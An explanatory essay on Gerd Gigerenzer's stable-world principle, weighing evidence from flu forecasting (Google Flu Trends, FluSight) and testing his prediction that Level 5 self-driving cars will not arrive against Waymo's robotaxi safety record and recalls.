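# Gerd Gigerenzer's stable-world principle and his forecast about self-driving cars

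## The stable-world principle and the evidence for it

Gerd Gigerenzer is a German psychologist who studies how people make decisions with little information and time. He is a director emeritus of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin and heads the Harding Center for Risk Literacy in Potsdam, which works on how patients, doctors and others understand statistics. Most of his research concerns heuristics, simple rules for making decisions by using a little information and deliberately ignoring the rest. For example, an outfielder can catch a ball without computing where it will land by keeping his eyes on it and running at a speed that keeps the angle of his gaze constant. In 2022 Gigerenzer published *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, a book for general readers about what people can and cannot sensibly leave to algorithms. In it he predicts that cars able to drive anywhere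 without human backup will not come, based on a general claim he calls the stable-world principle.

Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, repeats the principle from page 39 of the book: complex algorithms do best in "well-defined, stable situations in which large amounts of data are available", while human intelligence "has evolved to deal with uncertainty", whether data are plentiful or scarce. He also means that in unstable situations simple rules typically do as well as complex algorithms, and sometimes better, with far less data. This is stronger than the literal claim that algorithms do better in stable situations than in unstable ones, which hardly anyone would dispute. The stronger claim is the one worth testing because it could be wrong.

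### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The principle grew out of a distinction between risk and uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Gigerenzer states it in the terms of the statistician Leonard Savage. Let *S* be the set of all future states of the world that matter to a decision, and *C* the set of all their consequences. Savage called the pair (*S*, *C*) a "small world" if the decision-maker knows both sets completely. In a lottery, for example, *S* is the list of numbers that could come up and *C* is the list of prizes. A lottery is also a situation of risk, because the ticket buyer can work out the probabilities.

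Under uncertainty, things can happen that nobody thought to list. Probabilities have to add up to 1 over all possible outcomes, so they can't be assigned when the list of outcomes is incomplete.

Chess is more stable than a flu epidemic. Its rules determine every possible position, a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and the rules will be the same next year. Nobody can list everything that could happen in next winter's flu season, because it may involve strains that have not evolved yet and news stories that send worried but healthy people to the doctor.

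Chess is a slightly imperfect example because it is a small world only in theory. Savage thought it "ridiculous" to apply his own theory to chess, which is far too large to work through. Chess programs win even though few of the probabilities are known. For machines, the important condition seems to be that the rules don't change.

### Why a complex model can lose

A complex model can usually imitate a simple one, so it is not obvious why it should ever predict worse. The standard explanation splits a model's error into parts. Gigerenzer, in his slides for *Psychological AI*, writes it as

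total error = (bias)² + variance + noise.

Suppose a forecaster draws many training sets from the same population and fits the same kind of model to each. Bias is the gap between the average of the predictions and the true average. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average from one training set to the next. Noise is the variation that no model could predict. Extra parameters (the numbers a model adjusts to fit its data) tend to lower bias, because the model can fit more patterns. They also tend to raise variance, because the model also fits chance features of its particular training set, which is called overfitting.

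In an invented example, a simple model has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1. Its error apart from noise is the squared bias plus the variance, or 9 + 1 = 10. A complex model with a bias of 1 and a variance of 16 has a larger error, 1 + 16 = 17. Ten times as much data cuts each variance to roughly a tenth, so the simple model's error falls to about 9.1 and the complex model's to about 2.6. This is why the principle includes the condition that large amounts of data are available.

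The formula assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, so it can't by itself support the part of the principle about stability. Machine learning researchers often make this assumption true by setting aside a random part of their data and testing the model on it, which is called out-of-sample prediction. Gigerenzer wants them to test out-of-population prediction instead, by training a model on the past and testing it on the actual future, or training it in one hospital and testing it in another. More data from the old population doesn't help if the new population is different.

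In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2021), the econometrician Jennifer Castle compares how two forecasting methods perform when an average suddenly shifts. One is a model fitted to the old average, and the other is a rule that repeats the latest observation. Suppose flu accounts for 2% of doctor visits for years, until a new virus raises the figure to 5%. The fitted model's forecasts are then about three percentage points too low every week until somebody re-estimates it. The repeating rule is off by three points once, and the next week it forecasts 5%. When the average is stable, however, the repeating rule is less accurate, because its forecast includes last week's random error, which doubles the error variance.

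### Google Flu Trends against last week's number

Gigerenzer's main example is Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu-related doctor visits in the United States from Google searches. Its engineers examined about 50 million search terms, tested 450 million models and settled on 45 variables, which they combined in a linear formula. They trained the formula on data from 2003 to 2007. When they tested it on data from 2007 to 2008, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the weekly figures of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

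Swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009. Flu had been high in winter and low in summer during the training years, and Google's estimates were too low for months. The engineers responded by raising the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, sometimes by more than 50%. Google updated the model again in 2013 and 2014 and shut the service down in 2015.

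*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022), which Gigerenzer co-wrote, offers a one-line alternative. Its recency heuristic predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. For example, if the share was 2.0% last week and is 2.2% this week, the heuristic misses by 0.2 percentage points, an error of about 9% (0.2 divided by 2.2).

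The heuristic's average error was also 9% over the whole period for which Google's predictions exist, March 2007 to August 2015, compared with 20% for Google Flu Trends. In percentage points, the errors were 0.20 and 0.38, respectively. The heuristic was more accurate in every year and through every update of Google's model. It was also more accurate in most weeks in each of the ten US surveillance regions.

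The heuristic's advantage came from using last week's official figure, not from simplicity alone. Google's original formula, built on search terms, left that figure out. A linear regression with two fitted parameters did as well as the heuristic when it had the same single input. Another one-number rule, which repeats the figure from a year earlier, missed by 0.73 points on average, almost twice Google's error. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues had already called the service's large errors "largely avoidable" in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014).

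The heuristic's 9% error also depends on CDC figures that were revised after publication, and a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues reran the comparison on first-published figures, for the weeks where these exist, the heuristic's error rose to 13%, still below Google's 20% but by a smaller margin. They also concede that nobody can say exactly why Google's model failed, because Google kept it secret.

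Studies outside flu forecasting also support simple rules. In 2015, Green and Armstrong collected 97 published comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods and found that complexity raised the error by 27% on average. William Sherden's comparison of economists with simple rules fits the principle even better, because it includes both stable and volatile quantities. The economists were more accurate on very stable quantities, such as government spending, and the simple rules were more accurate on volatile ones, such as interest rates. The two were about equally accurate on growth in national output.

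The evidence supports the claim that simple methods can beat complex ones much more directly than the claim that people beat algorithms. The recency heuristic is itself a very short algorithm, and its link to human intelligence is that people rely on recent experience when conditions change. In a bail study that Gigerenzer cites, a two-input rule matched complex models and outperformed professional judges.

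### What the critics said

The *International Journal of Forecasting* published the flu study with four commentaries and a reply. All the commentators agreed that forecasters should test complex models against simple ones, but they disagreed about what the flu result means.

Castle thinks the study confuses simplicity with adaptability. A model that always predicts the same constant is about as simple as possible, but useless for most purposes. The recency heuristic does well because its predictions change as soon as the data do, and a complex model can be designed to do the same. She also points out that the heuristic must fail during exponential growth. If cases double every week, a rule that repeats last week's number is 50% too low every week, when hospitals most need the warning.

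In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tried two versions that use the latest trend. One repeats it, so if the share rose by 0.2 points last week, it predicts another rise of 0.2. The other carries forward only 44% of the trend. Neither improved much on plain recency over the 2007 to 2015 data. That is a fair reply for weekly flu visits in those years, but it doesn't really answer the point about exponential growth, since weeks of steep growth are few and will have little effect on an average over eight years.

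Moss objects in *Commentary on "Transparent modeling of influenza incidence"* that a forecast one week ahead comes too late to help prepare for an outbreak. Forecasting further ahead is harder, and he thinks it requires a more complex model.

In their *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Ben Taieb and Taylor raise the most theoretical challenge, which is to the bias-variance argument itself. They note that very large models do not always behave as the textbook trade-off predicts. In that trade-off, error on new data first falls as a model gains parameters and then rises as the model overfits. With neural networks and some other models, researchers have found that error can fall again. Once a model is large enough to fit every training example exactly, adding more parameters can improve its predictions on new data. This is called double descent, and it means that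 nobody can infer from a model's size alone that it will overfit.

Gigerenzer has since co-authored a paper on model parsimony that supports part of this objection. *Is Ockham's Razor Losing Its Edge?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reviews the benefits of models with more parameters than data points and concludes that science sometimes needs the more complex model.

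Double descent seriously weakens the principle's step from "many parameters" to "high variance". The step about changed populations survives, because double descent is a finding about new samples from the same population, and Ben Taieb and Taylor knew of no study of it in forecasting. A network that predicts very well in ordinary winters may still fail in a summer epidemic. Katsikopoulos and colleagues similarly argue that remedies for overfitting in general do not protect a model against an unforeseen shock.

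Ben Taieb and Taylor also made the more practical objection that the study tested only one country's flu series, and that complex models perform worst on a single short series. A model trained on many regions at once can learn from the same disease spreading at different speeds and scales, with less risk of overfitting. The reply called this an excellent direction for research, and flu forecasters have since tried it.

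### Later flu forecasts

Some later evidence supports recency over short horizons. *Towards the Use of Neural Networks for Influenza Prediction*, which Aiken and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in a later version in 2021, compared a neural network, two linear models and a random forest (an average over many decision trees). According to Gigerenzer, in the published version none of the models beat recency one to two weeks ahead, but the neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. He concludes that recency is a sound rule only for the very near future. He also cites a study of February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 had disrupted the usual course of flu. Exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent weeks the most weight, predicted best in that study, and no other model consistently beat recency.

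The largest test is FluSight, a contest the CDC has run since 2013, in which research teams submit flu forecasts every week of the season. Since 2022 they have predicted hospital admissions. The contest's baseline is more or less the recency heuristic with error bars. Its central forecast for each coming week is last week's number, and the range around it comes from the size of past weekly changes.

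Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, scored the forecasts on accuracy and on how well their stated ranges fitted the outcome. Only six of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. Both counts include the contest's own combined forecast. The poor result in the first season is partly excused by a lack of data, since reporting of flu admissions had only just become mandatory and the modelers had almost no history to train on. Gigerenzer could reply that this supports his point about data.

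Recency has since fallen behind. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared the baseline with the combined forecast, which is the median of the teams' submissions, using scores where higher is worse.

| Season | Baseline's score against the combined forecast, national | Same, states and territories |
|---|---|---|
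| 2022–23 | 43% worse | 37% worse |
| 2023–24 | 36% worse | 35% worse |
| 2024–25 | 78% worse | 66% worse |

The last row fits the principle poorly. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes a 2024–25 season that rose late, peaked twice and reached more than 50,000 admissions a week, when neither of the previous two seasons had reached 30,000. If simple rules work best when the world is unstable, this should have been recency's best season of the three, but it was the worst. Castle's doubling example probably explains much of this. Flu in 2024–25 climbed and fell steeply instead of jumping to a new level and staying there, and a rule that repeats last week's number lags behind during both the rise and the fall.

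Gigerenzer has a partial defense. The scores average over the current week and the three after it, and he grants that recency works less well at the far end of that range. The winner was also a pool of about thirty forecasts, not a single big-data model. Short memory also helped in 2024–25, which illustrates Castle's point about adaptability, though it did so inside a more complicated system. When Frutos and colleagues weighted the teams by their recent accuracy, a national median forecast that looked back two weeks scored 9% better than the unweighted one, while one that looked back six weeks scored 8% worse.

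Single complex models have started to win too. In *Flusion*, Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe the top entry of 2023–24. Hospital admissions data then covered only one season of normal flu, so they added two older flu records and trained on many places at once, much as Ben Taieb and Taylor had suggested. Most of the model's strength came from a machine-learning component trained on all these sources together. But Ray and colleagues left four pandemic-affected seasons out of the training data, including the swine flu season of 2009/10. This made the training data more stable, so the win is little evidence of how Flusion would cope with another pandemic like the one in 2009.

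*Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) describes an entry that uses the kind of network best known for generating images. It ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and first of 36 in the turbulent 2024–25 season. On the relative score, which corrects for teams that skip difficult weeks or places, it ranked 11th, still well ahead of the baseline. One season is limited evidence, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that complex models fail when conditions change.

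The part of the principle about the amount of data has held up better. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), large networks often did best at forecasting flu-like illness, which had a long record. A network with only a few units did best on hospital admissions, for which there were three years of data.

The flu forecasts also provide a little evidence about human judgment. Admissions rose sharply and then peaked between October 2022 and January 2023, and nearly every FluSight entry gave ranges that were far too narrow. In the worst week, the combined forecast's 95% ranges for one week ahead contained the true number only 29% of the time. Mathis and colleagues mention one entry whose 95% ranges contained the true number more than 80% of the time over those months, and its name indicates that it relied on human judgment. This is the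 only direct comparison of people with models in all this flu work, and the result is what Gigerenzer would expect. It is weak evidence, though, because the entry submitted too few forecasts to qualify for the full-season ranking, and a forecast can contain the true number simply by giving wide ranges.

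## What Gigerenzer predicted about self-driving cars

Gigerenzer applies the stable-world principle to driving because traffic involves people, whose behavior he considers too unstable for algorithms to predict well. He does not rule out every kind of self-driving car. His forecast depends on the distinction engineers draw between two levels of automation.

### The levels of driving automation

The usual definitions come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an engineering body that writes standards for the vehicle industry. SAE distinguishes six levels of automation by how the system and the person divide the driving.

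| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | All the driving |
| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | All the driving, within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | All the driving, within set conditions, and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing |
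| 5 | The same, wherever and whenever a human driver could drive | Nothing |

A passenger can sleep through a trip at Level 4 or Level 5. The levels differ in where and when the car can drive. A Level 4 car has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, weather and other conditions its makers built it for. If it is about to leave that domain and nobody takes the wheel, it has to stop safely on its own.

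A Level 5 car has no such limits. SAE's example is a car that can drive on every mapped road in the United States that a human could. It only has to match a typically skilled driver, so it may pull over and wait during a white-out snowstorm or when the road floods.

Level 4 is a very broad category. It has included airport shuttles on enclosed tracks for decades, and it would also include a taxi that drove itself through every American city but stopped for snow. Makers assign the levels themselves, according to what they designed the car to do. SAE does not think any set of tests could determine a car's level conclusively, and a car designed for Level 5 would still be Level 5 if it came to a road it couldn't handle.

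### The forecast and its target

In a hostile review, the blog Performative Bafflement quotes the book's central sentence: "There will be no self-driving cars (Level 5 automation)." Instead, Gigerenzer expects people to redesign cities and roads to create the stable environment that algorithms need. His example is "wired highways from which human drivers are banned", and he calls this outcome Level 4.

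In an interview about the book, Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, Gigerenzer describes a Level 5 car as one that can drive safely "under the full range of driving conditions without any human backup". He says, "I predict that we will not have self-driving cars of this kind," and thinks we will likely get Level 4 in restricted areas instead.

His definition is slightly stricter than SAE's, whose levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the car, not how safely the car drives. SAE also allows remote assistance at Levels 4 and 5, in which staff outside the car advise it when it cannot resolve a situation by itself. A car that relies on a remote person to take over the driving is Level 3 at most. Taken literally, "without any human backup" could exclude any car that ever needs advice. SAE's definition is probably the fairer test, since Gigerenzer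 uses SAE's labels.

Gigerenzer explicitly directs his forecast at Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla. According to Gigerenzer, Musk promises Level 5 every year for the following year. "Every year" may be a jibe, but Musk did make such predictions. Hochschule Osnabrück's *Mythen des autonomen Fahrens I* (2018) recounts that in 2015 he expected fully autonomous vehicles in about two years. At a Tesla investor day in 2019, he predicted that the next year the company would have a million cars on the road so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes an article in The Ringer that equated this with Level 5. Both deadlines passed without such a car. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* places even Tesla's later product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), below Level 3.

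Gigerenzer was right about Musk's dates, but expecting delays didn't require a theory of unstable worlds. Skeptical engineers at the time thought the work would take years or decades, according to Hochschule Osnabrück. Gigerenzer's forecast is more interesting than theirs because he gives a reason why the work might never succeed.

Performative Bafflement objects that customers had already been able to book a fully autonomous car for two or three years when Gigerenzer was writing. Waymo, a sister company of Google, ran the best-known service in Phoenix, Arizona. In McKinsey's *‘The inflection point has arrived’*, Waymo's Saswat Panigrahi recalls talking to the first ten people to try a fully autonomous ride there, in 2019. But the cars drove only in part of the Phoenix area, which makes them Level 4, so they don't contradict Gigerenzer's statement about Level 5. He also acknowledges in the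 Fractal interview that Level 4 technology already exists. However, he invites the confusion by dismissing "commercial fairy tales that self-driving cars are just down the road" without naming a level.

### Why he expects Level 5 to fail

His main reason is that people are unpredictable. He names human drivers in the Fractal interview, but the argument applies equally to a cyclist swerving around a pothole or a pedestrian stepping into the road while looking at a phone. In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, he says more generally that algorithms are not good in unstable situations, such as those involving human behavior.

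Gigerenzer also doubts that faster computers will help, arguing that computing power is sufficient for only certain kinds of problems. Speaking about superintelligence rather than driving, he told Behavioral Scientist that a car with millions of horsepower is still a car. He meant that a deep neural network is a sophisticated form of regression and will remain one however much computing power it gets.

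The unpredictability of people is weaker evidence than it looks that self-driving cars can't handle traffic. A driver mostly has to anticipate the next few seconds, and can often correct a bad guess almost immediately. Predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime within a year, one of Gigerenzer's usual examples, requires looking much further ahead, without the chance to correct a mistake so quickly. Even in a flu study that Gigerenzer cites, where no complex model beat the recency heuristic, the predictions were for one to two weeks ahead, far longer than a car needs. On the other hand, a bad guess in traffic can kill somebody, and a car that drives everywhere will meet many rare situations.

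Two of his other examples are about how neural networks recognize images. Penguin Random House's description of *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* connects self-driving cars with what Gigerenzer calls the Russian tank fallacy. In one version of the story, the US Army trained a program to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and it was right every time. Analysts later realized that the photographs showed the American tanks on a sunny day and the Russian tanks on a cloudy day, so the program had learned to detect brightness.

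The story is probably a legend. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected versions going back to 1992 but could not find an original source. The versions differ on whether the misleading clue was the weather, the time of day or the film processing. Researchers in the early 1960s did build a system to find tanks in aerial photographs, but they reported no such failure and were already correcting for differences in brightness. Gwern suspects that the story began as a speculative question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about this work at a conference.

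The problem described in the tank story is real even if the story is not true. Gwern accepts that networks can learn incidental features of their training data, but thinks the story exaggerates the danger. The story suits Gigerenzer's argument very well because its fuller versions illustrate the difference between out-of-sample and out-of-population prediction. In these versions, the network passes a test on photographs that the researchers had held back (out-of-sample), and fails only when the Pentagon supplies new ones (out-of-population).

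Gigerenzer's other example is the American school bus. He says a child who has seen one or a few can recognize the rest, while a deep neural network needs thousands of pictures. Even then, the network may classify a picture of only horizontal yellow stripes as a school bus. This error is good evidence that networks recognize buses differently from people, but much weaker evidence about how often a self-driving car would make a dangerous mistake, because roads rarely look like that picture.

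Engineers could plausibly fix the problems in both examples, for example by photographing tanks in all weathers or training a network on striped pictures that are not buses. Neither problem involves unpredictable people. The examples are therefore reasons to expect Level 5 to take a long time, but only the argument about people gives much reason to expect that it will never come.

### Two futures

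If algorithms cannot cope with unpredictable people, a society that wants automated driving can either take people off the road or make them more predictable. Gigerenzer describes a possible future for each option.

In one scenario, roads are closed to human drivers, as on the wired highways. Forbes (2024), in a journal review of *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, notes that autonomous driving is already possible where cars have reserved lanes and pedestrians have separate walkways.

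In the other future, people still drive, but their cars monitor them and report traffic violations to the police. Forbes adds that the car might also report to the driver's insurance company. Gigerenzer describes this as constant surveillance with immediate rewards and punishments. He relates such systems to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who thought that outside influences control behavior and that freedom is an illusion. Gigerenzer expects the method to work, in the sense that AI can deal more easily with people who follow rules and behave consistently. But he wants people to stay in charge of technology, and he presents the book as a defense of personal liberty.

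The automated cars in these futures are possible because they no longer have to cope with everything that people might do. Performative Bafflement is therefore wrong to mock this as a contradiction in which self-driving cars are first impossible and then report everyone to the police.

Forbes uses the 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg to illustrate the pressure on people to adapt. An Uber test car struck her in Arizona (Forbes says Texas) as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. Forbes writes that she could have survived if the safety driver had been vigilant or if she had not been walking on the highway. A society that relied on keeping pedestrians away from the cars would be moving toward the first of Gigerenzer's futures.

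### Never, or not soon?

Gigerenzer gave no date for his forecast about Level 5, but his wording fits "never" better than "not soon." The phrases "there will be no" and "we will not have" are unqualified, and people will not become predictable just because time passes. However, his remark about cars "just down the road" fits "not soon," which would be enough to contradict Musk. The "NEVER" in capitals was written by Performative Bafflement, not Gigerenzer.

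In the Fractal interview, Gigerenzer warns readers against using "current AI applications" in uncertain situations and recommends building causal thinking, intuitive psychology and intuitive physics into AI. An AI that understood people in this way might not have the weakness he describes. The most charitable reading of his forecast is therefore that the present kind of AI will never reach Level 5, but he doesn't make this qualification when discussing cars.

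A later interview may suggest a softer position. In the notes for El Podcast's *Why AI Still Loses to Humans*, the host summarizes the likely future as Level 4 plus changes to infrastructure, "not human-free level-5 everywhere", and says progress is limited by the instability of the world, "not just compute". Both claims are weaker than the book's. If Level 5 cars existed in only one country, for example, the book's forecast would be wrong, but the host's version could still be right. However, these are the host's words, and none of the quotations attributed to Gigerenzer in the notes are about cars. The closest is his general claim that AI works well "where tomorrow is like yesterday" and falters under uncertainty.

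### What would count against him

The forecast contains four claims that can be checked separately.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Level 5 will not come. | A car drives itself safely wherever and whenever a typical driver in its region could. |
| Level 4 will spread in restricted areas. | Services close down or remain confined to a few small areas. |
| Level 4 will require rebuilt roads and restrictions on human drivers. | Large services operate on ordinary roads among ordinary drivers. |
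| The obstacle is unpredictable people, and more computing power will not remove it. | Cars cope better with people as computing power grows, while the people and streets stay the same. |

The claim about Level 5 has no deadline, so it can be refuted but never finally confirmed. Each year without a Level 5 car supports it only slightly. A carmaker could not refute it merely by labeling a car Level 5. The absence of Level 5 cars would not prove that a technical barrier was the cause, because companies may also have business reasons for limiting where their cars drive, as SAE notes.

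Gigerenzer's claim that Level 4 would spread was fairly safe because the technology already existed. A self-driving taxi that operated in every American city but stopped for snow would confirm that claim without refuting his claim about Level 5. Yet the taxi would have to deal with millions of unpredictable people, so the forecast could come true even though the reasoning behind it failed.

The claim about roads is therefore more informative. Gigerenzer says that Level 4 "requires a stable environment and humans that are more predictable", yet Waymo's cars in Phoenix already shared ordinary streets with ordinary drivers. He could reasonably defend the principle by replying that Waymo got its stable environment by choosing an easy place to drive, but Waymo did so without rebuilding the city. He also says only that Level 4 "may eventually" mean a ban on human drivers, so one small early service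 is not enough to refute him, though a large one would be much harder to reconcile with his forecast.

The claim about the obstacle is the hardest to test, because companies tend to add computing power, data and better designs at the same time. It could also be wrong for a reason unrelated to computing power. If the cars handled pedestrians well but got stuck at flooded roads and construction sites, Gigerenzer could still blame an unstable world, but he would have been wrong about which part of it was the problem.

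## How robotaxis have done since 2022

Waymo runs a driverless taxi service, with nobody in the car to supervise. It opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In late 2025 CBS News counted five cities, these four and Atlanta. The company has since added Miami and begun expanding into Orlando. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

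Baidu, the Chinese search company, has also run taxis without a supervisor inside since 2022, and by late 2025 it was giving about 250,000 such rides a week. Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened a service in Las Vegas in September 2025, using vehicles without steering wheels. Tesla started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to supervise, and began offering some rides without one in January 2026. Of the American companies, only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS. Without mileage nobody can calculate a crash rate, so the safety evidence is almost entirely about Waymo.

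### How a robotaxi copes with people

A Waymo car tracks everything around it with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It carries a detailed map of the streets, made in advance, so it doesn't have to locate the lanes and traffic lights from scratch. Software predicts where each nearby person and vehicle could go in the next few seconds, chooses a path that leaves room for the likely possibilities, and repeats the calculation with fresh data. If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, for example, the car can slow down in case the cyclist swings out, and speed up again if the cyclist doesn't.

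The car also stays within its operational design domain, which California has to approve. In November 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expansion of Waymo's domain to San Diego and Sacramento, among other areas, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

Waymo employees assist the company's cars remotely. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) calls them "fleet response" agents. They respond to queries from the cars, but the software does the driving.

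### The safety record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a driver through June 2026 and were in roughly 180 crashes that injured somebody, whoever was at fault. It estimates that human drivers would have been in about 1,020 such crashes over the same distance, so its cars had 82% fewer. Its cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 at the human rate, or 95% fewer.

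The human rate comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. This last adjustment favors Waymo. Without it, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, but Waymo's 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

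Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in 2025, using 56.7 million miles. IIHS has since done an independent study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Its researchers used the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

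| City | Driverless miles through June 2026 | Injury crashes against human drivers (Waymo) | Crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–24 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 million | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 87% fewer | not studied |

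San Francisco is Waymo's best large city in one column and its worst in the other. The columns measure different things over different years, and Waymo gives dense districts extra weight, which may also raise its score there. Both studies find an advantage in San Francisco, but the size of that advantage is quite uncertain.

The kinds of crash matter more to Gigerenzer's argument than the total. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, compared with 93 expected at the human rate, and cyclists in 9, compared with 65. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the numbers were 15 and 404. Drivers most need to anticipate other people in these situations. The improvement was smallest, at 48%, for front-to-rear collisions, which include those where another driver hits the Waymo from behind.

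The comparison has limits. Human averages include drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re accounted for the age of the cars by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims. Nobody has comparable mileage data for sober drivers. Waymo's cities also get hardly any snow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles belong to older versions.

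Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, or about three per 271 million miles. A driver with exactly that death rate would have a 4% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 23% chance of five or more. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately.

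### When conditions changed

Most of Waymo's well-documented failures involve situations in which the normal rules of the road had temporarily changed.

The trouble with school buses is a partial exception, because American drivers often meet stopped school buses. Waymo had designed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the new software sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo corrected the software in November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of no collisions.

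The violations continued. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than people around school buses, and that Austin's schools had reported five more incidents. One later violation, on January 12, 2026, was due to human error. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, the Waymo stopped and sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

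In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents came after it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Federal investigators are also examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

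On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent, and with so many lights out, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road, in some cases blocking each other. After a public hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, recorded that at least three cars hindered emergency services and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

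Waymo apologized and announced an update to make its cars cross intersections more decisively where the traffic lights are out. California's new rules also let officials clear self-driving cars from an emergency area and set standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

In May 2026 Waymo issued a recall because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

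Robotaxis have done worst on freeways. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April 2026, several of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs or into lanes closed for construction. Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began gradually restoring freeway rides in late July.

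The incidents also resumed. Waymo counted eleven between October 1 and November 9 in which cars entered closed lanes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. It reported no collisions or injuries from them. In another case, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. On November 11, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide.

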